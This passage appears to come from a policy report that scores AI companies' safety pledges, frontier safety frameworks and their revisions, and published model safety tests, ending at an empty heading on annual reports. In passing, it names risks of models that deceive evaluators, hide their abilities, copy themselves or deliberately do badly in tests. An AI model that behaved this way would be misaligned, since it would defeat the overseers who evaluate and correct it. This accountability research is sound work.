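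The pledges also changed between rounds. In July 2023 they covered only models more powerful overall than the best then available, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. In September the White House changed this to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. Read literally, the July pledges didn't apply to a signatory's newest model if it was weaker than GPT-4. The researchers avoided this problem by scoring every company on its flagship model at the end of 2024. This treats companies alike but may hold some to promises they hadn't made.

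Earlier signatories scored higher, but time probably explains little of the difference between the first two rounds. The July group had 17 months to publish evidence and the September group had 15, yet their averages are 24 percentage points apart. Wang and colleagues suggest that the pledges suited the first group's business better. Apple, however, had only five months, and its 13% might have risen with another year.

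Membership of the Frontier Model Forum is a better predictor of a company's score. The forum's six members took the top six places and averaged 74%, against 41% for everyone else. All six had signed in July 2023. Inflection, the only July signatory outside the forum, scored 37%, below the average for September signatories. But part of the gap comes from the rubric, because membership itself can earn a company two points, or nearly 7 percentage points.

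The pledges also have no clear end date. President Biden's executive order on AI has been rescinded, but nobody cancelled the pledges, which the companies said they would follow until regulations on the same issues came into force. California's SB 53 covers some of those issues, such as publishing an approach to catastrophic risk, but not others, such as watermarking. A researcher repeating the exercise now would have to decide which of the eight pledges still applied.

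### The Seoul commitments

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because companies promised to publish frameworks for handling severe risks from their most advanced models. Each framework would define the thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable and explain what the company would do if a model reached one. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework by December 2025, about 19 months after the summit. The eight that had not included all three Chinese signatories: MiniMax, 01.AI and Zhipu (now Z.ai).

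The eight are 40% of the signatories, but they include all three Chinese companies and five of the other 17. Three companies are too few to support a conclusion about China, and Zhang and colleagues point out that the failure isn't specifically Chinese. Signing dates also matter a little, because MiniMax and 01.AI joined after the summit and so had less time than Zhipu, which was among the 16 companies that signed there.

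A count made after December 2025 would need more careful interpretation. California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a framework and follow it since 1 January 2026, and New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, takes effect a year later. A company that published its first framework in 2026 may have done so to comply with SB 53 rather than to keep its pledge.

The count also gives a vague framework the same credit as a detailed one, and it doesn't reflect later changes to a framework. Anthropic still counts as having published one, even though it has since dropped its promise to pause development.

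Other Seoul promises leave much less public evidence. The strongest is "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if a company can't bring the risk below its own threshold. Outsiders can check whether a company kept that promise only if it announces that a model has crossed a threshold, and the company does the measuring itself. If no company reports a crossing, researchers can't tell whether the models were safe enough or the tests were too easy.

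In December 2024, 17 Chinese developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, also signed commitments under China's state-backed AI Industry Alliance to assess the safety of their models before release. Not all of them published the results. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack skills, but it hasn't disclosed what it found.

### The White House accord of September 2026

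On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from six companies signed the voluntary "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Dario Amodei for Anthropic and Elon Musk for xAI. The accord is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

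The accord commits the signatories' companies, which the 2023 statement on extinction did not do. Its text, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), includes the words "each of our companies are committed to doing this".

The companies agreed to four layers of controls and to regular meetings on standards. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), citing a White House statement, reports that the companies accepted dates for several of these commitments at a meeting with the administration on 3 December. The table's last two columns are one reader's judgement of what public evidence could show.

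| Term | Date | What outsiders could confirm | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls on cyber, biological and chemical dangers | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 | The announcement | Whether the controls work |
| Internal team to check the controls | 31 December 2026 | That the team exists, if the company says so | Its resources and authority |
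| External auditor or evaluator | 31 December 2026 | Who it is, if either party says so | What it examined and found |
| Independent board committee | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 | Its members, and perhaps whether it met | What it learned and what it ordered |
| Regular meetings on standards | None reported | That meetings took place | Any standards the companies don't publish |

The process for internal controls is the only item that the companies agreed to announce. A company that hasn't announced it by the deadline has therefore failed to meet its pledge, and confidentiality is no excuse. For the other items, silence would be as hard to interpret as it was in 2023, because a company could, for example, hire an auditor on time without telling anyone.

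The board committee should be among the easier items to check at Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia, since listed companies tell investors which directors sit on their committees. Its deadline is the least strict, though, because a company that "will aim to" hold a meeting hasn't broken its pledge if the meeting is late. Coders will also need a rule for deciding which company a pledge applies to, because Musk signed for xAI but the White House listed SpaceX at the December meeting.

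An audit would be the best evidence of compliance, because an outsider would have looked inside the company. But the accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two companies could each report a clean audit after very different examinations. A coder should therefore give separate points for hiring an auditor, publishing what the auditor examined and publishing what the auditor found.

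The accord is more specific than the 2023 pledges about who must check the controls and, since December, about when. It seems weaker on disclosure. The 2023 signatories promised to publish their models' limitations and safety tests, while none of the accord's four layers requires a company to publish a result. Both documents use the word "robust" without defining it. If the companies followed Wang and colleagues' advice to report after six months, their first reports would be due at the end of March 2027.

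In the accord, the companies promised controls to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". A single publicly confirmed break-in by a signatory's model would show that its controls had failed. A year without one would be much weaker evidence that the controls worked, because the victim might not notice a break-in and the company might not disclose it.

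## Scoring published safety frameworks and their revisions

Published safety frameworks differ widely in how much they commit a company to do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., December 2025) scored the promises in the 12 frameworks that companies had published, many of them because of their pledge at the Seoul summit. The researchers work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk. They have since revised the study, but the scores still apply to the 2025 frameworks, including a version of Anthropic's that the company has replaced.

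### How the scores are built

The researchers used 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the whole process. The criteria come from an earlier SaferAI proposal, which adapts practices from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Three of the six researchers also co-wrote that proposal, so they were scoring companies against criteria they had helped write. They call the proposal aspirational and expected low scores.

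Each criterion has a checklist and a scale of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A company gets 0 if it doesn't mention the subject and 50% if it has a structured approach with important gaps. It scores lower for writing "we may consider" than for writing "we will". The researchers weight the criteria by importance within each group and average the four groups. Anthropic's group scores of 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% therefore give it an overall score of 34%.

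One researcher scored the first three groups and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all 780 scores, and the team discussed them until few disagreements remained. No second person scored everything from scratch, as one did in Wang and colleagues' study of the White House pledges, so nobody can calculate a kappa. The team publishes a quotation and its reasoning for every score, more than 100,000 words in all, so readers can challenge any score.

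Such a challenge could change the order at the top, because Anthropic leads OpenAI by only one point. The criterion on halting development counts for 3.25% of the total score (20% of 65% of 25%). If the reviewers had given Anthropic 25% on it instead of 50%, its total would have fallen by 0.8 points, erasing most of its lead.

The median total is 18%. A company that copied the best-scoring practice on every criterion would score 54%, so most companies could improve a great deal by adopting their competitors' practices. G42, an Emirati company, came third with a framework that SaferAI helped write. The researchers disclose this, but it would have been better for an outsider to score G42. Meta finished a point ahead of Google DeepMind because Stelling and colleagues scored only the frameworks, whereas the Future of Life Institute graded Google DeepMind higher.

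### What companies promise to disclose

The table gives each company's total and its scores on three criteria about disclosure.

| Company | Total | Sharing test results | Reporting its risks publicly | Informing governments and other companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 90% | 75% | 90% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| G42 | 24% | 25% | 50% | 90% |
| Meta | 21% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
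| Google DeepMind | 20% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| Amazon | 18% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| xAI | 16% | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| Magic | 11% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% | 50% | 50% | 25% |

The rubric's two transparency sections together make up only 2.5% of the total score, so their separate scores are a better measure of disclosure than the total.

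OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic make the clearest promises to publish risk assessments. OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its tests, the results in each risk category and its reasons for going ahead with a major release. Microsoft promises to publish a model's risk classification and the relevant evaluations. Anthropic promised to publish summaries of its evaluations. Stelling and colleagues say that three companies commit to continuing disclosure, but list four that scored 75%. The fourth is xAI, which seems to have earned its score by naming the risks it covers. Its 25% for sharing test results better reflects what it promised to publish.

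Companies differ more over what they would tell governments. G42 promises the United Arab Emirates government "more detailed information", and Amazon describes sharing information on threats with government agencies. OpenAI mentions working with governments but doesn't specify what it would share.

Anthropic earned its 90% partly by committing to "notify a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed protection beyond the company's second safety level. Google DeepMind got 50% for "aiming" to inform "appropriate government authorities" if a model reached one of the company's danger thresholds and posed a material risk to public safety. Neither company names an agency, so the scores differ mainly because only Anthropic made a firm promise.

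Google DeepMind scored 10% for explaining who makes its safety decisions. The low score makes sense because its framework refers only to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without naming them. The previous version named three councils.

None of the 12 companies promised to let outside evaluators write their own reports without interference. This weakens the other promises, since a company that controls what evaluators publish can publish test results as promised and still leave out the worst ones.

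### Which catastrophes the frameworks name

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the same 12 frameworks without scoring them. METR tests AI models for dangerous abilities and introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023. The counts below come from the paper's list of the dangers each company covers, after one reader grouped similar terms.

| Danger | Frameworks naming it | Companies |
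|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | 11 | All except Cohere |
| Cyberattacks | 10 | All except Cohere and Naver |
| Nuclear or radiological weapons | 6 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Nvidia, xAI |
| AI that automates AI research | 6 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Loss of control, misalignment or autonomy | 5 | Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft, Naver, xAI |
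| Mass manipulation | 2 | Google DeepMind, Nvidia |

Cohere lists malware, which a generous coder could count as a cyberattack. METR's list also leaves out some dangers that OpenAI monitors less formally. Stelling and colleagues credit OpenAI with covering models that copy themselves or deliberately do badly in tests, which would put OpenAI in the loss-of-control row. Even with both changes, Meta, G42, Cohere and Nvidia name neither loss of control nor automated AI research.

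Cohere is unusual in explaining why it leaves some dangers out. It excludes nuclear weapons and self-copying AI because it considers studies of their likelihood "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". Stelling and colleagues scored this explanation only 10% because they wanted supporting literature or outside validation. The explanation is still more informative than an unexplained omission, because readers can dispute the reasoning.

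A company can name a danger in its framework without committing to do much about it. Google DeepMind names misalignment but calls its misalignment thresholds "exploratory and intended for illustration only", and does not set a level of risk it would refuse to accept. The median score across the 12 companies for measures against loss of control was 6%.

METR's list covers dangerous abilities rather than outcomes, so it doesn't include extinction. Companies that describe outcomes set very different thresholds. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI uses more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Meta's outcomes include widespread economic damage from fraud and scams.

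### Coding a revision

Two of the companies, xAI and Google DeepMind, changed their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them. xAI's February 2025 draft said what the company "would" do. The August version mostly changed this to "may", and replaced a commitment to notify law enforcement "immediately" with "we may notify". xAI also removed specific danger thresholds, including those for cyberattacks that Grok 4, released in July, had exceeded.

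To find such changes, a researcher needs dated copies of every version. Anthropic publishes a change log, and old files such as its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.1, remain on its servers. For other companies, the researcher may need a public web archive or copies saved at the time. A program can then mark every word that differs between two versions.

Comparing two versions of a safety framework line by line works well for small edits but badly for a complete rewrite, where nearly every line changes. It is better to break each promise into parts first: what triggers it, what the company must do, what exceptions apply and when the duty ends. The researcher then fills in these parts for both versions and compares them.

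Each part then needs a code, and the following rule is one way to assign it:

- **Weaker:** the old wording required action in some situation where the new wording doesn't.
- **Stronger:** the new wording requires action in some situation where the old wording didn't.
- **Reworded:** both require the same action in the same situations.

If a change makes a framework weaker in one situation and stronger in another, coders should record both effects. Ideally, they shouldn't know which version came first or how the company described the change.

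By this rule, xAI's change from "would" to "may" counts as weaker, because a company that only "may" act never has to. Google DeepMind's changes are harder to code. Version 2.0 of its framework had a threshold for AI that substantially speeds up AI research, for example by doubling the 2020–2024 rate. Version 3.0 uses "historical rates" as the comparison and drops the example. Outsiders can't tell whether the threshold moved, so recording the lost precision in a separate column would be more accurate than guessing.

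Stelling and colleagues list only changes that lowered a score, while Google DeepMind announced its revision under the title "Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework". A fair coding would include every changed promise, whether the change strengthened or weakened it.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The original 2023 version of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, set out levels of AI ability and the protections each would need, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put those protections in place in time. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company as saying the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" when safety work falls behind.

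Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced that pledge with narrower ones. The table compares version 3.0 with Stelling and colleagues' description of version 2.2. One reader assigned the codes.

| Part of the pledge | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Anthropic can't provide the protections a model requires | Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, and either a clear lead or strong evidence that all close competitors have contained the risk | Weaker |
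| Action | Pause training of more capable models | Delay development and deployment "as needed" | Reworded for training |
| Exception | Anthropic might lower its protections if a competitor had the same dangerous abilities without equivalent protections | No promise to delay outside the two situations above | Weaker |
| End | Adequate protections are in place | The same, or, if Anthropic was in the lead, when it believes it no longer has a significant one | Weaker |
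| Models already released | Withdrawal as a last resort | No equivalent promise | Weaker |

Suppose Anthropic has no clear lead over several competitors, and one of them has safeguards too poor to contain the risk. Version 3.0 does not commit Anthropic to delay in this case. Under version 2.2, it would have had to pause or openly rely on the exception for competitors. Stelling and colleagues quote a further condition of that exception, which required Anthropic to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

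The new trigger also depends on the definition of "highly capable", which for now means able to compress two years of AI progress into one. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, but couldn't speed up AI research that much, wouldn't trigger a delay. Anthropic promises to keep its existing protections for such models.

Version 3.0 is mostly stronger on disclosure. Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it assesses the overall risk and explains whether the benefits justify it. In some cases an outside reviewer must comment publicly, and Anthropic won't restrict what the reviewer publishes, except for confidential information. This is close to the promise on which all 12 companies had scored zero. But version 3.0 drops the commitment to notify the US government, which had helped Anthropic earn 90%.

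A total score would barely reflect any of this. If Stelling and colleagues cut Anthropic's score for halting development from 50% to 10% and changed nothing else, Anthropic's total would fall by 1.3 points. That would be roughly enough to put OpenAI first, but it is a small drop for the change that most press coverage focused on.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases its commitments don't cover. Anthropic first addressed pausing in such cases in version 3.1, and its change log describes that version's edits as mostly clarifications. That description fits this edit, which is coded as "reworded" because a promise to consider pausing doesn't require a pause in any situation.

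Other edits since February deserve more attention:

- In May, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. It had covered damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19 and now covers comparable damage, which is stronger. But the model must now be able to stand in for scarce world-class experts, where before it only had to help significantly, and that is probably weaker.
- In July, Anthropic redefined "highly capable". If AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down, so that overall progress stays level, the model no longer qualifies on the ground of faster progress. This can narrow the pledge to delay without changing a word of it.
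- Also in July, Anthropic stopped promising fully unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance and set a minimum of 200 employees. In the same version it promised to disclose publicly when it redacts a report.

A researcher who compared only the passages about pausing would have missed the new definition. Change logs help, but they are the company's own account, and the coder still has to decide what effect each edit has. In May 2025, for example, the same month Anthropic first implemented its third level of security, it removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers that level had to stop. Anthropic gave reasons in the log, including that few employees could steal a model, but the change still weakened the requirement.

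### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

In a post about version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gives three main reasons for the rewrite. First, its tests hadn't shown clearly whether the biological risk was high or low. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these results didn't show that it was high. Even a long laboratory trial was inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Second, governments had done less than Anthropic hoped, and US policy had shifted towards competitiveness. Third, some of the strictest protections might be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible".

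Anthropic says in the policy that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also mentioned "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some conclude no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. He also describes a worry that if Anthropic can't keep such a commitment, other companies have little reason to make one.

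Anthropic had always described its policy as a living document, and it says it had not yet reached the levels where the strictest protections would apply when it changed its pledge to stop. On that account, it withdrew the pledge without having broken it, but the difference is small for anyone who had relied on it. A pledge to stop matters most when a developer has much to lose by stopping, and Anthropic withdrew this one as that loss was becoming clear.

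The argument about competitors is reasonable but not new. Anthropic could have foreseen in 2023 that other companies might carry on, and version 2.2 already had an exception for that case. Because of that exception, Anthropic's summary of the old policy is slightly misleading in describing the earlier commitments as applying regardless of what others did. Governments' slow response is better evidence that circumstances had changed, since Anthropic says it had hoped for their help by the time it reached the hardest levels.

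Defenders can also argue that rigid rules distort judgement. A company that must pause when a model crosses a threshold has a reason to conclude that the model hasn't crossed it. But Anthropic still has a similar incentive under the new policy, because it decides whether it has a significant lead.

Anthropic's revision compares well with the others as disclosure. Anthropic published its reasons and a new text that anyone could compare with the old one, and Stelling and colleagues cite the revision as evidence that companies can explain such changes. They found no clear justification for the changes by xAI and Google DeepMind. A coder should therefore record the direction of a change and the quality of the explanation separately, so that a weaker commitment doesn't count as a stronger one because it was explained well.

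### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to describe in their published frameworks how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, among other subjects, but lets them choose the thresholds. Developers that materially change their framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. New York's similar RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits.

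Developers may sign the European Union's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, so regulators may know a good deal that the public doesn't. The code is stricter than California's SB 53 about what frameworks must contain. It requires measurable risk levels, including at least one the model hasn't yet reached, whereas SB 53 only allows thresholds to have several levels.

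SB 53 requires the large developers it covers to publish a framework, so the existence of one is now almost no evidence of candour. The contents are still useful evidence, because a company can comply with either exact thresholds or generalities. The law may encourage generalities, since California can fine a company for not following its own framework, and wording such as "may" leaves the state less to enforce. A precise promise is therefore better evidence of candour than it was before 2026, because the company now risks a penalty by making it.

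xAI and Google DeepMind published their revisions in August and September 2025, months before SB 53 took effect, so it would be a mistake to blame the law for every vague phrase. The companies may have been preparing for it, since legislators had introduced the bill in January, but the timing alone can't show that.

Researchers can separate required disclosure from voluntary disclosure by recording which laws applied to a document when it was published, and giving credit for candour only where the company goes beyond them. In 2026, a large developer would get no credit for describing its thresholds, but it would get some for promising to let outside reviewers publish their criticism or for giving a detailed estimate of the remaining risk.

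Anthropic's disclosures allow an unusually direct comparison because it publishes one framework for its legal duties, the Frontier Compliance Framework of December 2025, and maintains a voluntary one, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In the voluntary policy, it uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, "such as existential threats", and says it isn't adopting any legal definition. That mention of existential threats scores 3 on the 0–4 scale used earlier, and SB 53 doesn't require any company to name them.

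The voluntary policy is therefore the better source for what Anthropic chooses to say, but the company can also withdraw those statements more easily. A coder who found only the compliance framework would miss the reference to existential threats. Reading only the voluntary policy could lead a coder to mistake its goals for legal obligations.

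## Counting the safety tests published with each model

In a safety framework, a developer says how it will test future models. Researchers can then check each release for published test results. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm, did this in 2026 for nine Chinese developers and found published safety results for 31 of 857 models, or 3.6%. The low figure depends partly on what SemiAnalysis counted as a model.

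### What SemiAnalysis counted

The SemiAnalysis review covers releases from 2021 to 15 September 2026. A Reuters story in The Indian Express names the companies as Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) describes the method in more detail. SemiAnalysis listed 741 models meant for products and 116 research models, and recorded each one's release date, its licence and whether its weights were available. It then searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports for safety results.

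A result counted only if it concerned a named model and gave a figure or a substantive finding. It could cover harmful output, toxicity, privacy, refusals, dangerous capabilities or resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. General claims that a company had trained or tested its models for safety didn't count. DeepSeek, for example, says in a public document that it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks, but readers can't connect these tests to a result for any particular version.

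The strictness makes sense because any company can claim to have tested a model, but outsiders may be able to check a published result by testing the same model themselves.

| Outcome | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| Result matched to the model, published by launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| Result matched to the model, published later | 22 | 2.6% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |
| Unexplained remainder | 13 | 1.5% |

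Neither news outlet explains the remaining 13 models. Perhaps they came with general safety claims, or with results that SemiAnalysis couldn't tie to one version. Counting all 13 as disclosures would raise the share only to 5.1%.

The 22 late results are less useful than the 9 early ones, especially for models with downloadable weights. If a test reveals a serious danger after release, the company can't take back the copies people already have.

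SemiAnalysis cautions that finding no result doesn't prove that nobody ran a test. Results may also exist in documents that it missed or didn't search. In July 2025 CAICT, a Chinese state-linked research institute, released safety evaluations of 15 models: nine from Alibaba, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek. It rated nine of the 15 a medium risk. But most of the results CAICT has reported are anonymous, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, so readers can't match them to particular models. Even if CAICT had named all 15 and SemiAnalysis had added them to its 31, the share would have been only 5.4%.

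### Choosing the denominator

Developers often release a model in several sizes, along with versions for tasks such as coding. SemiAnalysis didn't apply a main model's result to these variants, so a company that tested only its main model and released seven variants would have a result for one model in eight.

The invented example below shows how much this can matter. Company A has released three generations of models, each with a flagship and seven smaller variants, and has published safety results for its two newest flagships. Company B has released three flagships and no variants, and has published results only for the oldest.

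| Releases counted | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| All releases | 2 of 24 (8%) | 1 of 3 (33%) |
| Flagships only | 2 of 3 (67%) | 1 of 3 (33%) |
| Newest generation only | 1 of 8 (13%) | 0 of 1 (0%) |
| Newest flagship only | 1 of 1 (100%) | 0 of 1 (0%) |

Company B looks four times as open as Company A if we count every release, even though Company B has published fewer results and none for the model it now sells. SemiAnalysis warned against ranking the nine companies by their shares for a similar reason: the companies name and number their versions differently.

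Leaving out research models would barely change the real figure. Even if all 31 models with results were product models, the share would rise only to 31 of 741, or 4.2%. Leaving out small variants could change it much more. The share would reach 50% if the list shrank to 62 models, about seven per company over nearly six years, and still included all 31 with results. That is a plausible number of flagships, but the news reports don't give the number of flagships among the 31.

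The best denominator depends on who will use the count. SemiAnalysis's count of all releases is right for someone about to download a small model, who wants a result for that model because a variant may refuse fewer dangerous requests than the flagship does. A researcher studying catastrophic risk should care most about the strongest models, which are the most likely to give expert-level help with a weapon.

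A measure of present disclosure practice should leave out superseded models, though they belong in a history of disclosure. Pooling releases since 2021 can hide a recent improvement or decline, so a yearly breakdown would be more informative.

Limiting the count to frontier models also requires a rule that coders can apply to decide which models qualify. California's threshold of 10^26 computing operations is precise, but developers seldom publish how much computing they used. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) avoids the problem by comparing eight leading models, one per company, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max. This method doesn't put companies with many variants at a disadvantage, but it lets a company look good by testing only its flagship.

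### Tests for catastrophic dangers

Most of the results that SemiAnalysis accepted could be unrelated to catastrophic risk. A toxicity score counts as much as a test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. Anywhere from 0 to 31 releases could therefore have a published result on a catastrophic danger.

SemiAnalysis reported separately that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published dangerous-capability tests covering all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. This finding matters more for catastrophic risk than the 3.6% figure, and it doesn't depend on how many small variants a company releases. The standard is demanding, because a developer that published thorough cyber tests but nothing on the other two risks would fail it. A table with a column for each risk would show which tests were missing.

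A single category can combine risks that a developer tested for with risks that it didn't. The Future of Life Institute's comparison, for example, has one row for biological and chemical risk. According to the entry for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's evaluations covered biological dangers but not chemical ones. A coder who recorded only "yes" in that row would credit Anthropic with testing for both.

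China's latest AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2026, warns that models might deceive evaluators, hide their abilities or obtain resources without permission, so missing test results don't mean that nobody in China has considered these dangers. But SemiAnalysis says that the framework imposes no requirements linked to what a model can do, and that China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users.

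The LessWrong post *emergency response measures for catastrophic ai risk* says DeepSeek did "no documented safety testing whatsoever" before it released the weights of its v3.2 model. DeepSeek has reportedly run tests that it did not publish, so a lack of documented testing does not show that it did none.

### No matching figure for American companies

The Reuters story gives no comparable figure for American developers, so the 3.6% can't show that Chinese companies disclose less. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports or model cards for some major launches, but counting only those launches would leave out their other models. A fair comparison would include every small, specialised and superseded American model, without applying one model's result to another.

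A comparison of test counts would have to account for California's SB 53, which now requires the large developers it covers to publish reports with new frontier models. Comparing only releases from before 2026 would largely avoid this problem.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) applies the same criteria to American and Chinese companies, though it includes only two Chinese ones. A foundation model is a general-purpose model on which other products can be built. This third edition of the index, published in December 2025, scored 13 developers on what they disclose about their flagship models.

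Wan and colleagues ask 100 yes-or-no questions, each worth one point. Thirty-four are about the data, computing and other resources that went into a model, 30 are about the model itself, and 36 are about its use. Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices. For the other six, including Anthropic, xAI and both Chinese companies, the researchers used an AI agent to help gather public information.

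Two researchers independently scored all 1,300 combinations of company and question and agreed on 89.4% of them, a figure they didn't correct for chance. The average score before the companies replied was about 31 out of 100, which implies chance agreement of about 57%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore about 0.75, better than the roughly 0.51 for the study of the White House pledges.

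Companies could then challenge their scores and add information, which raised the average by 9.7 points to 40.69. Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) gives the average as 40, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the index's own web page, rounds it to 41. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those that didn't. They may be more open in general, but writing their own reports also let them publish facts the researchers would never have found.

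The search for documents was imperfect. For the six companies without a report, the AI agent found information that the human team had missed on an average of 13 questions per company, and the humans found information that the agent had missed on an average of 8. SemiAnalysis looked for different material, but these gaps are a good reason to take its caution about missing results seriously.

The 2024 average was 58, so the headline finding is that transparency is declining. The size of the fall is hard to interpret because only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same and the researchers deliberately made several stricter. Individual cases are better evidence. For instance, Meta described restricted behaviours in its report on Llama 2 but published no technical report for Llama 4.

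### High scores without catastrophic risk

Five of the 100 questions make up the section on risks. They ask whether the developer discloses:

- the risks it considered
- results of its own risk tests, by the time of release
- the code and prompts needed to repeat those tests
- which outsiders evaluated the model before release
- which outsiders it hired to evaluate the model's risks

Five more questions cover mitigations, including protection against theft of the model, and another covers risk thresholds. None of the five risk questions requires the company to mention a catastrophe.

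| Company | Total out of 100 | Risks out of 5 | Mitigations out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 5 | 4 |
| Writer | 72 | 2 | 2 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 3 | 3 |
| Anthropic | 46 | 3 | 4 |
| Google | 41 | 1 | 2 |
| Amazon | 39 | 2 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 3 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 1 | 1 |
| Meta | 31 | 1 | 0 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | 18 | 0 | 1 |
| Midjourney | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 14 | 0 | 0 |

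The paper also gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28 in one passage, but only the totals in the table produce its average of 40.69.

The total score is a very poor guide to what a developer discloses about catastrophic risk. A company could score 95, the same as IBM, without answering any of the five questions on risks. One that disclosed everything about risks and mitigations but nothing else would score 10, below every company in the index.

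IBM earned full marks for risks, which is a fair reward for its openness, since it was the only company to publish a risk test that outsiders could repeat. But the test results that Wan and colleagues quote from its report cover everyday harms: explicit content, deception, discrimination, harmful information, violence, substance abuse and leaks of personal data. None of these categories specifically measures loss of control or help with biological weapons.

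The quoted results are also for Granite 3.0, but the index scored Granite 3.3. IBM may have reported the newer version's results elsewhere. Under SemiAnalysis's rule, results for one version wouldn't count for the other.

OpenAI scored only 35 overall because it disclosed almost nothing about its training data and computing, but it got three of the five points for risks and four of the five for mitigations. The system card for its earlier o1 model covered dangers ranging from biological weapons to self-replication. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, got more than twice OpenAI's overall score despite earning fewer points for both risks and mitigations.

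Only four of the 13 companies published risk results by the time of release: AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. That 31% is a share of flagship models, one per company, while SemiAnalysis's 1.1% is a share of every release since 2021. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability results. Wan and colleagues suggest that capability results help sell a model, while risk results could invite lawsuits.

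The risk scores show no clear split by country. DeepSeek, Google and Meta each got one point for risks, while Alibaba and xAI got none. Two Chinese companies are too few to say much about China, but this comparison is like-for-like, unlike SemiAnalysis's count.

A developer can also score zero despite having published relevant information. Stanford University says that xAI shares no information about the risks of its models, and Wan and colleagues gave it no point for risk thresholds. Yet in February 2025 xAI had published a draft safety framework with specific danger thresholds. The researchers may have discounted it because it was a draft, or because they were scoring one model, Grok 3.

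A researcher could make the index more useful for catastrophic risk by splitting the question about test results into four questions, one each on everyday harms, biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control. Based on the results quoted in the paper, IBM would get a point only for everyday harms.

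## Annual reports and securities filings

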